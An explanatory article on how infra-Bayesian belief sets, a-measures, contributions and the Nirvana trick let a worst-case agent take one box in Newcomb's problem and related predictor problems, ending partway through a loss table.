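# How infra-Bayesian belief sets handle Newcomb-like predictors: the pseudocausality condition and its critics

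## Newcomb's problem and why a single prior over environments does not fit it

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and maximises expected reward under it. An infra-Bayesian agent has a convex set of distributions (any weighted average of two members is also a member) and rates each plan by its expected reward under whichever member is worst for that plan. Kosoy and Appel built the theory for reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing what follows. The theory also bears on an older puzzle in decision theory about how to act when something has already predicted what one will do. Such situations are called Newcomb-like, after Newcomb's problem, the best-known example.

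### The boxes and the two arguments

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A predictor, usually called Omega, has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. Omega sealed the boxes before the agent arrived, so the agent's choice cannot change their contents.

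| | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing |
|--|--|--|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box is full or empty. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one option beats the other in every state of the world.

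The argument for one-boxing uses expected value. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) assumes a predictor with 99% accuracy. It defines an option's expected value as the sum of its values in each possible state, each multiplied by the probability of that state given that one chooses the option. One-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

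The two arguments use the same payoffs but different probabilities. Suppose the agent assigns the same probability p to the box being full under both options, because the choice cannot change the contents. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better at every value of p, as the dominance argument concludes.

The handout includes the doubt that such a predictor could exist. Kosoy answered this doubt in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that brains obey the laws of physics, so a large enough computer could in theory predict everything a person would do. The assumption is weaker still for an agent that is a deterministic program, since a predictor could run a copy of it.

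Three decision theories matter for what follows.

Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects and holds fixed whatever the action cannot influence. Choosing one box or two cannot influence what the boxes contain, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

Evidential decision theory rates an action by the reward an agent would expect after learning that it had chosen that action. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

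Updateless decision theory evaluates plans as they look before any observation, chooses one that covers every possible observation, and then follows whichever part applies. The theory also recommends one-boxing, because a predictor that reads plans pays more to an agent whose plan is to one-box.

Evidential decision theory handles Newcomb's problem, but *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of a recent series of introductory posts on infra-Bayesianism, sets out other problems with predictors in which it loses, and at least one in which causal decision theory loses too. Updateless decision theory is supposed to win in all of them. Kosoy, one of the creators of infra-Bayesianism, said on AXRP that nobody had given updateless decision theory a full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism supplied one. Much of the dispute with critics is over how much of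 updateless decision theory the formalism captures.

### What an environment may depend on

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of past observations. Policies here are deterministic unless stated otherwise. A history is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the latest action. A policy and an environment together generate a probability distribution over histories.

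*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* lets an environment's next observation depend on the complete history and the latest action, but on nothing else. If two agents have the same history and take the same action, the probabilities for their next observation must therefore be the same, even if the agents would have behaved differently in other circumstances.

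A predictor breaks that rule, as Parfit's hitchhiker shows. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) uses this case to explain why commitments can be useful. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city if it is going to hand over a reward on arrival. The driver is good at predicting this and, for simplicity, we assume perfect at it. The agent's policy can be either "pay on arrival" or "refuse on arrival". The agent first observes whether it gets the ride. Until then, both policies have produced the same history, so any environment must assign the ride the same probability under both. But the driver offers the ride with probability one to an agent who would pay and with probability zero to an agent who would not. No environment can behave this way, because the observation depends on a future action that will never happen if the driver leaves.

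A policy-dependent environment supplies the missing input. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines one as a map from a policy and a sequence of past observations to a distribution over the next observation. (Past actions drop out of the inputs because a deterministic policy and the observations already fix them.) Newcomb's problem takes two lines in this notation:

- one-boxing policy, nothing observed yet → $1,000,000 with certainty
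- two-boxing policy, nothing observed yet → $1,000 with certainty

The outcome of $1,001,000 never occurs, since it would require Omega to be wrong.

The original Newcomb's problem is easier to model than the hitchhiker. Its only informative observation is the payout, which arrives after the only action. It can therefore be modeled by an ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing yields a thousand, and an agent that believed in this environment would one-box. The agent would be wrong about the mechanism, because in this environment its choice fills or empties the box. No similar environment is available for the hitchhiker, or for the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts.

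Now suppose the agent keeps the true picture, in which Omega settled the contents beforehand. It then has two candidate environments, "the box is full" and "the box is empty", with prior probabilities p and 1 − p. By the dominance argument, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every p, so no prior will make the agent one-box. The natural repair is to let p vary with the policy under consideration. That gives the right answer, but it replaces the single prior over environments with the policy-dependent map.

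Experience may not correct this mistake. An agent that holds only these two candidates and plays the game repeatedly will two-box, find the opaque box empty, and grow surer each round that it is always empty. It soon predicts its own payout perfectly. It is wrong only about what would have happened if it were a one-boxer, and that error costs it $999,000 a round. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes policy dependence as a challenge to the standard assumption that the environment is fixed independently of the agent's policy, and cites earlier work in which a common type of learner can fail to reach the best policy for this reason.

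### Realizability

The other difficulty arises even without predictors. A learning agent starts from a class of hypotheses, and most theorems about learning assume that the truth is one of them, which is called the realizability assumption. For example, Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, take the true environment to be unknown but to belong "to a known countable family". If the assumption holds and the prior gives the truth any positive probability, then by a classical theorem the agent's predictions about what it will actually observe converge to the right ones.

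When it fails, the agent may or may not do tolerably well. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which opens the same series of introductory posts, illustrates this with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If the agent starts with every bias equally likely and sees s heads in n flips, it gives the next head probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate, this probability settles at one half, which is false but usable. If they come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the probability never settles. At the end of each long block, the agent gives about two-thirds probability to the side that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next block.

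Realizability is hard to believe of any agent in the real world, because the agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses and the world is too complex for that. A predictor makes it even harder to believe, because if Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot also have a perfect model of Omega, which would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Kosoy gave an intuition on AXRP for why Bob cannot have a perfect model of himself, which is that someone who hears a prediction of his own behaviour is free to do the opposite. An agent whose world contains its own predictor therefore cannot expect to find the true environment among its hypotheses.

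The argument supports little more than "cannot expect". A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out that learning does not always require simulating the thing learned. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and the learner knows only that the number is either the size of the largest fully connected group of nodes or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general. Yet the learner can find out which function it is by asking about one graph in which every node is joined to every other. The answer will be the number of nodes if the function measures the largest fully connected group, and one if it measures the largest unconnected group. A reply in the same thread accepted the example but called it contrived. It argued that nobody is likely to specify a class of hypotheses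 that one can write down and learn from in practice, and that also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right as a judgement of plausibility, which is all the case for infra-Bayesianism requires.

Some researchers have tried to keep realizability while admitting predictors. Reflective oracles, a construction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Kosoy was a research associate), allow agents to include one another among their hypotheses. Kosoy objects that the agents must agree in advance on an oracle and a type of prior, which is an odd assumption for agents that have had no previous contact.

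### The 2020 proposal

Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out their alternative in a sequence of online posts. The first, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems and Appel with the writing and fleshing out the proofs. The work grew out of Kosoy's earlier research on forecasting with incomplete models, in which a hypothesis can specify a single property of the world, such as "every other bit in this sequence is zero", and leave the rest unspecified. The set of all distributions with that property then replaces the single distribution a Bayesian would use. Such sets were already used in imprecise probability and mathematical economics, and Kosoy says the main novelty is connecting them to reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Appel now recommend that newcomers start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*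 instead of their own posts, whose notation is obsolete.

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to handle two difficulties together: true environments that lie outside the hypothesis class, and environments that depend on the agent's policy. Kosoy treats the second as a special case of the first, arguing that an agent cannot model whatever is modelling it. The hitchhiker problem suggests that policy dependence can be a difficulty even when the predictor is easy to model. The driver's rule is simple, and an agent with only two policies is easy to simulate, yet no environment can express the rule, because an environment does not take the agent's policy as an input. More computing power would not change that. So a theory that can handle worlds too complex to describe does not automatically handle predictors, and a claim that it does needs a separate argument.

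Sets of distributions do help against some predictors without further additions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor, Omega, that offers bets on two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega chooses which question to ask, and is good at predicting both the truth and the player's answers. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth. Whatever he believes about how Omega chooses, he must consider one of the two answers at least 50% likely to be correct, so he always expects to gain at least five cents by betting. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong, so his actual expected loss is 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475).

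Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the story, holds a belief set containing every distribution in which the two questions are fair, with no restriction on how Omega chooses between them. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega picks the question she will get wrong. Betting therefore has a negative worst-case value, while declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

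The same method gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. The agent's belief set contains "the box is full", "the box is empty" and every mixture of the two, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over that set. The worst case for either choice is that the box is empty, which gives $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The agent therefore takes both boxes, just as the Bayesian did.

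The calculation fails because the set includes a world in which the agent takes one box and finds it empty. A reliable Omega never lets that happen, but the agent has no direct way to exclude it because, as Kosoy put it on AXRP, "it's going to predict what I will do" is not a legitimate hypothesis in the standard framework. Diffractor and Kosoy did see a possible way around this. In a worst-case evaluation, which member of the set counts depends on the policy being evaluated, so the policy already has some bearing on which environment the agent plans for. This leaves open what must be added to a set of distributions before an agent that reasons from the worst case will take one box.

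## Sets of measures, worst-case value and updating

The belief set that led the agent to take both boxes is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions that is closed, meaning it includes its boundary. Credal sets are also used outside infra-Bayesianism. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) applies them to statistical learning where the distribution that generates the data may change between training and deployment. It argues that one can infer a suitable credal set from a finite sample of training sets.

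Credal sets are enough for an agent that makes a single choice, but only if it observes nothing beforehand.

### Worst-case value

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an observer learns only that at most 25 are red. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25, but assigns no relative likelihoods to these distributions. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. It differs from low confidence in a probability, because an unconfident Bayesian would still average over the possible proportions to get a single probability for red.

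The worst-case value of an option is the lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives it. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red has a worst-case value of 0, because there may be no red balls, and a bet that pays 1 if it is black has a worst-case value of 0.75. Someone who holds both bets receives 1 whatever the colour, so the pair is worth 1, although the separate values sum to only 0.75. The values would add up under a single distribution, but here each bet has a different worst member, while the pair is evaluated under one member at a time.

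Adding mixtures to make a set convex does not change its worst-case value. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected rewards, so it is never lower than both.

The infra-Bayesian literature uses the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member of the set. Murphy picks with full knowledge of the policy the agent has already chosen. Diffractor and Vanessa use this device to guarantee a minimum expected reward. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value, and higher if the world is not in fact hostile. Some of the literature uses losses instead of rewards. Murphy then picks the member with the highest expected loss, and the agent chooses the policy that minimizes this loss. If loss is defined as one minus reward, the same policies are optimal under both conventions.

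An agent facing an opponent that knows its policy might want to randomise. The theory uses deterministic policies but still allows this, because the agent can request a random number from a generator in the environment and act on the result. Diffractor and Vanessa prefer this because the generator may be biased, insecure or missing, and the agent's beliefs can reflect that. A random policy, by contrast, assumes a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can observe.

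### Weighted hypotheses and Murphy's choice

A Bayesian who is unsure which of two distributions is right gives each a weight and rates a policy by its weighted average reward. An agent that leaves the choice to Murphy uses no weights and rates the policy by the lower of the two rewards. Infra-Bayesianism combines these methods. Its hypotheses are sets, and a prior gives each set a weight. To rate a policy, the agent finds its worst-case value within each set and then takes the weighted average of the results:

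value of a policy = w₁ × (worst case in set 1) + w₂ × (worst case in set 2) + …

Murphy can pick any member of each set but cannot change the weights.

Suppose the observer of the urn has two hypotheses: that at most 25 of the balls are red, and that at least 60 are red. The reward for winning a bet is again 1.

| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|--|--|--|
| At most 25 red | 0 | 0.75 |
| At least 60 red | 0.6 | 0 |
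| Each hypothesis weighted one half | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Murphy also picks the hypothesis | 0 | 0 |

The observer prefers the bet on black when the hypotheses are weighted, but without weights both bets are worthless, because Murphy can pick a hypothesis that makes either one lose. The weighted prior is equivalent to a credal set in which the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.625. Each member of this set is a weighted average of distributions, one taken from each hypothesis.

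An agent can assign weights to hypotheses even when the truth is too complex to describe, because a hypothesis that is a set can contain the truth without describing it exactly. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but requires too much computation, replace each hypothesis with a manageable set that contains it, and keep the weights. These weights do not have to be the probabilities that each hypothesis is the true one, and often they cannot be, because sets may overlap and several may contain the truth. It seems safer to interpret them as how much the agent minds doing badly under each hypothesis. An agent that does not want to choose weights can leave the choice of hypothesis to Murphy too, as in the last row of the table.

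The weights also keep one very cautious hypothesis from determining the agent's whole policy. Suppose every second bit in a sequence comes from a source the agent cannot model. If its only hypothesis leaves those bits unrestricted, the agent will never bet on them. If it also gives some weight to the hypothesis that those bits are usually 1, a good policy is probably to bet on 1 occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing. The agent then gains reward if the second hypothesis holds and loses little otherwise.

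### A-measures

When an agent observes something, it arrives on one branch of what could have happened. Conditioning each distribution in a credal set on the observation discards how probable that distribution made the observation, and also how much reward it promised on the other branches. An a-measure retains both. It is a pair consisting of a scaled probability distribution λμ and a constant b, with neither λ nor b negative. Its value for a reward function f is

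λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

The value of a set of a-measures is the lowest value among its members. An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0.

The scale λ is the weight of the present branch under that member. Immediately after an observation, λ equals the probability that the member assigned to the observation, though later rescaling can push it above one. The constant b is the expected reward from branches that did not occur. The agent can no longer change b, but b still affects which member is worst.

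Many different sets of a-measures are equivalent. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the set contains the a-measure (λμ, b). Adding an a-measure with the same λμ and a larger constant does not change the worst-case value, because the new member has a higher value and Murphy never picks it. Adding a member that has the same constant and extra measure anywhere does not change the worst-case value either, since rewards are never negative.

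Less obviously, we can also add a member by moving mass from an existing member's measure into its constant. Suppose a member has a measure of 1 on red and a constant of 0, so its value is f(red). We can add a member with a measure of 0.7 on red and a constant of 0.3. Its value is 0.7 × f(red) + 0.3, which is never below f(red) because f(red) is at most 1. The difference between the two members is a measure of −0.3 on red and a constant of 0.3. The 2020 theory therefore admits some signed measures, provided the constant is large enough to cover the negative part. Diffractor and Vanessa compare them to the negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in the results.

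The minimal points of a set are the members that cannot be produced from another member by additions of this kind. Some minimal point always attains the lowest value, so the agent can ignore the other members. Two closed convex sets give every reward function the same value exactly when they have the same minimal points.

Sets of environments contain a similar redundancy. Suppose one environment always shows a green light, another always shows a blue light, and a third shows green after action 0 and blue after action 1. Adding the third to a set that contains the first two has no effect on an agent that acts once, because the third behaves exactly like one of the others whichever action the agent takes. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the belief function as more fundamental than the set of environments. A belief function maps each policy to a set of a-measures over the histories that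 the policy can produce.

### The update rule

To update on an observation, the agent changes each a-measure in its set in two ways. It restricts the measure to the branch that occurred, without scaling it back up, and it adds the expected reward from the other branches to the constant. If r is the reward the agent's policy would have earned on those branches, the rule is

(m, b) → (m restricted to the observed branch, b + expected value of r under m on the other branches).

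Suppose an agent maximises worst-case reward and is unsure between two measures, each of which gives a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads (H) and 0.5 of landing tails (T). Under the first, a red card follows H, and the reward after T is 0. Under the second, a black card follows H, and the reward after T is 1. After H, but before the card appears, the agent can either bet on red, for a reward of 1 if the card is red and 0 otherwise, or take a certain reward of 0.3.

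| | First measure | Second measure | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
| **In advance** | | | |
| Bet on red | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.15 |
| **After H, conditioning each measure** | | | |
| Bet on red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **After H, keeping the constant** | | | |
| Bet on red | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
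| Take 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.15 |

In advance, the agent plans to bet on red if H occurs. If it conditions each measure separately after H, it abandons the plan and takes the sure 0.3. Calculated from the start, that choice guarantees only 0.15, while betting on red guarantees 0.5. The other update turns the first measure into 0.5 on red with constant 0, and the second into 0.5 on black with constant 0.5. These give the same values as the calculation in advance, so the agent keeps to its plan.

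The second a-measure no longer affects the worst-case value. Its constant makes its value at least 0.5 for any reward function, while the value of the first can never exceed 0.5, because its scale is 0.5 and rewards are at most 1. The second is therefore no longer a minimal point, and after H the agent acts as if the card were certain to be red. H gives the agent no evidence about the card, since both measures made H equally likely. The agent prepares for red because its guarantee depends on what happens if the first measure is right.

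Swapping the payoffs on T, so that it pays 1 under the first measure and 0 under the second, changes the constants to 0.5 and 0. The coin, the cards and the probabilities after H stay the same. Betting on red is now worth 1 under the first measure and 0 under the second, while the sure option is worth 0.65 and 0.15. The agent should now take the sure option, because its worst case is 0.15 rather than 0, so what the agent should do after H depends on what would have happened after T.

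Finally, the agent normalises the set. It subtracts the worst-case value of receiving 0 everywhere on the branch, then divides by the difference between that value and the worst-case value of receiving 1 everywhere on the branch. In the original example, the two worst-case values are 0 and 0.5. Normalisation makes the bet worth 1 and the sure option 0.3, without changing their order.

Updating a credal set can produce a set of a-measures that no credal set can represent. Economists already knew that conditioning each distribution can make an agent depart from its plan, and in 1993 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule equivalent to this update, stated in terms of preferences over actions.

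### Dynamic consistency and what it costs

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start. Diffractor and Vanessa required this of any update rule for the theory and proved that theirs meets the requirement. In the theorem, the agent has a hypothesis and a utility function, observes a history h, and holds fixed what it would do everywhere outside h. If one way of continuing after h has a higher worst-case value than another after the update, then the plan containing it also had a higher worst-case value in advance than the plan containing the other. If the two values are equal after the update, they were also equal in advance. The theorem covers hypotheses about predictors as well as ordinary ones.

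The reason is a simple relation between the two sets of values:

value in advance = (value in advance if h paid 0) + (stake in h) × (value after the update).

The stake in h is the normalising difference, which is how much the worst-case value rises if everything after h pays 1 instead of 0. Neither the stake nor the first term depends on how the agent continues after h, so both values rank continuations in the same order as long as the stake is positive. In the card example, the bet gives 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the sure option gives 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, as before.

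If the stake is zero, the update is undefined. Suppose we add a third measure to the card example, under which the coin always lands tails and T pays 0. Every policy now has a worst-case value of 0. The agent cannot discard this measure after seeing H, because updating does not remove members that assign the observation probability 0. The update turns the measure into an a-measure with scale 0 and constant 0, which remains the worst member whatever the agent does.

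A weighted prior over several hypotheses makes this less damaging. The agent can update each hypothesis separately and multiply its weight by its stake in h, just as a Bayesian multiplies a prior by the probability of the evidence. A hypothesis under which nothing matters after h has a stake of zero, so it no longer affects the decision. If the third measure were a separate hypothesis instead of a member of the same set, seeing H would eliminate it.

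To stay consistent, the agent must remember its policy and its utility on branches that did not occur. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows why the policy matters. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, tails pays 0.5 whatever the agent says, while heads pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and leaves the choice to Murphy.

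Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent would have said "tails" on tails. The constants are then 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent should say "tails", because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "heads". Now suppose the agent would have made the mistake of saying "heads" on tails. The constant for COPY falls to 0, so "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" has a worst case of 0, and the agent should say "heads". An agent that forgot what it would have done on tails could not tell which case it was in. If it simply conditioned both environments on heads, each answer would have a worst case of 0, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

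A Bayesian does not need to know what it would have done in other circumstances, because with a single distribution, the reward from other branches adds the same amount to every option and never changes the choice. When the belief set has several members, that reward can be large under one and small under another, which can decide which member is worst. No real agent can keep a complete record of what it would have done in every other circumstance. But under the theorem, agents that come close can update their beliefs as they go and still make the choices that the best advance plan would have made. Updateless decision theory makes those choices only by not updating at all.

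### Contributions and missing mass

Later work on infra-Bayesianism minimises loss and replaces the a-measure with a simpler object called a contribution. A contribution gives each outcome a non-negative number, and these numbers sum to at most one. If they sum to exactly one, the contribution is a probability distribution. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and a contribution's expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its number, so any shortfall from one counts as zero loss. Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss.

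Suppose the loss is 1 on red and 0.5 on black. A contribution with 0.5 on red and 0.2 on black is missing a mass of 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A distribution with 0.4 on red and 0.6 on black has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so Murphy prefers it. Missing mass makes a member less useful to Murphy because it adds no loss. If we scaled the contribution up to a total mass of one, its loss would be about 0.86 and Murphy would prefer it instead.

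If reward is defined as one minus loss, a contribution with total mass λ becomes an a-measure with scale λ and constant 1 − λ. The constant appears because the missing mass has zero loss and is therefore assigned the maximum reward of 1. A-measures are more general, because their scale and constant need not sum to one.

The theory uses closed, convex sets of contributions that contain the zero contribution. If a set contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. A smaller contribution never has a higher expected loss, so including it does not change the worst-case expected loss. This corresponds to adding a-measures that Murphy never picks.

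A belief expressed as a credal set is true if the set contains the true distribution. With a set of contributions, a distribution can belong to the set by degree. Its degree of membership is the largest fraction p for which p times the distribution is in the set. Suppose the policy's worst-case loss over the set is V and the true distribution has membership p. Murphy could have picked p times the true distribution, so p times the true expected loss is at most V, and the true expected loss is at most V/p. If V = 0.1, the expected loss is at most 0.1 with full membership and at most 0.2 with membership of one half, while membership of zero gives no guarantee.

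When a contribution describes an agent whose behaviour has been predicted, the missing mass is also the probability of a contradiction, in which the agent does something other than what the predictor foresaw. The agent's loss is zero in that case, so Murphy gains nothing by including it. In the reward convention, an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, with infinite or maximal reward, has the same effect.

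## Turning a predictor into a set of environments

For a worst-case agent to take one box, its belief set must rule out the case in which it one-boxes and finds the box empty. A single environment can do this only by treating the agent's choice as the cause of the box being full or empty. Even that is impossible in problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the observation comes before the action, because an environment has no access to the agent's policy. But Diffractor and Vanessa observe that Murphy looks at the policy before picking an environment, so the agent's choice of policy can affect which environment it ends up in. Their "Nirvana trick" uses this to make the environment match the policy.

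### One environment for each policy

The construction begins with a policy-dependent environment, such as the two-line description of Newcomb's problem, and turns it into a set of ordinary environments.

1. For each policy that the predictor might have foreseen, write one environment. It behaves as the policy-dependent environment would if the agent had that policy. With the policy fixed, the next observation depends only on the history and the latest action, as it must in an ordinary environment.
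2. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent ever acts against the policy that this environment assumes, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of infinite reward that ends the history.
3. Let Murphy choose among the environments, and have the agent pick the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

Murphy wants the agent's reward to be low, so he avoids any environment that gives the agent a chance of Nirvana. He can always do so by picking the environment that assumes the agent's actual policy, since the agent never acts against that one. If every other environment carries some chance of Nirvana, this is his only option, and

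worst-case value of a policy = its expected reward when the predictor foresees that same policy.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value on the right-hand side, just as updateless decision theory recommends.

The set has to include a Nirvana-free option for every policy. Otherwise some policy would have an infinite worst-case value, and the agent would choose it however badly it did in reality. The 2020 theory makes this a condition on all hypotheses. The agent never expects to reach Nirvana, and the infinite reward never enters the value of any policy. Its only function is to put Murphy off certain choices. (A large finite reward often does the same job, but not always.)

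The assumed policy is distinct from the forecast. Suppose Omega reads the agent's policy correctly but makes a mistake 1% of the time when filling the box. The box is then full with probability 0.99 in the environment that assumes one-boxing and 0.01 in the one that assumes two-boxing. In the first environment, a one-boxer who finds the box empty has still followed the assumed policy, so it gets $0 rather than Nirvana. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures as in the expected-value argument for one-boxing.

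### Newcomb's problem with and without Nirvana

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has two policies, so the construction gives two environments. Omega foresaw one-boxing and filled the box in the first, and foresaw two-boxing and left it empty in the second. The belief set contains only these two environments and their mixtures. The table gives the rewards, and the agent maximises its worst-case reward over this set.

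| | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
| **Without Nirvana** | | | |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **With Nirvana** | | | |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the agent takes both boxes, because Murphy can leave the opaque box empty whatever the agent does. Adding Nirvana means Murphy can leave it empty only if the agent two-boxes. Mixing the two environments does not help him, since any mixture gives the agent some chance of infinite reward. One-boxing therefore guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

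The agent one-boxes because of the consistency constraint rather than pessimism. In the upper half of the table, the agent is pessimistic but the constraint is absent, and it two-boxes. We can also enforce the constraint without pessimism by deleting the two mismatched cells. Each policy then has only one possible payoff, so the agent takes one box whether it judges policies by their worst case, best case or average.

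The reverse of the trick works for an optimistic agent, which rates each policy by its best case. If acting against the assumed policy brings infinitely negative reward, the best case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so this agent also one-boxes.

Pessimism matters here only because it makes the agent disregard an environment that leads to Nirvana when another gives finite reward. A Bayesian who gave both environments positive probability would assign infinite value to both policies and have no basis for choosing between them. The theory's own reason for using the worst case is that it guarantees a minimum reward, which best-case reasoning does not.

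The opaque-box problem illustrates the construction well but is a weak test of it, because the agent behaves just like an evidential decision theorist who gives a mistaken prediction zero probability, or like an agent that believes in an ordinary environment where one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing yields a thousand. Kosoy has pointed out that a classical reinforcement learner succeeds in the repeated version of the original problem.

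### Replacing Nirvana with a contradiction

Brittany Gelb's 2025 version of the construction has no infinite reward. It uses contributions, and the agent minimises its worst-case loss.

Gelb first defines a Newcombian problem as a policy-dependent environment together with a loss function. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The environment gives a distribution over the next observation at each step, and the loss function gives every complete episode a loss between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when the predictor foresees that policy. This definition doesn't specify what happens if the agent acts differently from the policy the predictor foresaw. We need to specify that to represent the problem as something an agent can face one action at a time.

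The associated supra-POMDP specifies it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard reinforcement learning model in which the world has a hidden state, the agent sees an observation that depends on that state, and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. A supra-POMDP replaces these probability distributions with sets of contributions, from which Murphy picks. For a Newcombian problem, it works as follows.

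- **States.** A state consists of a policy and the observations so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation, so the policy in the state is hidden from it.
- **Start.** No observations have occurred, and there is complete ambiguity over the policy. Murphy may pick any policy or any mixture of policies.
- **Matching action.** If the agent does what the policy in the state would do, the Newcombian problem gives the distribution over the next observation. The policy in the state stays the same.
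- **Mismatched action.** If the agent does anything else, the only contribution available is the zero contribution, which assigns 0 to every next state. All the mass on that branch is missing, which represents a contradiction.
- **End of episode.** The process returns to the start, and Murphy can pick a different policy for the next episode.

The number of states grows quickly, because each one contains an entire policy. Suppose an agent acts three times, choosing between two actions each time and receiving one of two observations between actions. It must decide what to do in seven situations (one at the first action, two at the second and four at the third), so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies.

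Newcomb's problem has only two policies and one action per episode:

| Policy in the state | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|--|--|--|
| One-box | Receives $1,000,000 | Contradiction |
| Two-box | Contradiction | Receives $1,000 |

Gelb sets the loss at 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. A contradiction adds no loss. If the agent one-boxes, its loss is 0 whichever policy Murphy picks. If it two-boxes, Murphy picks the two-boxing policy and the loss is 1, so the agent one-boxes.

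With these losses, Murphy has no reason to avoid a contradiction when the agent one-boxes, because the million also has a loss of 0. A finer scale gives him one. If $1,001,000 has a loss of 0 and $0 a loss of 1, with other amounts in proportion, then $1,000,000 has a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of about 0.999.

| | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing | Worst case |
|--|--|--|--|
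| **Mismatches possible** | | | |
| One-box | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| **Mismatches contradictory** | | | |
| One-box | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Two-box | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

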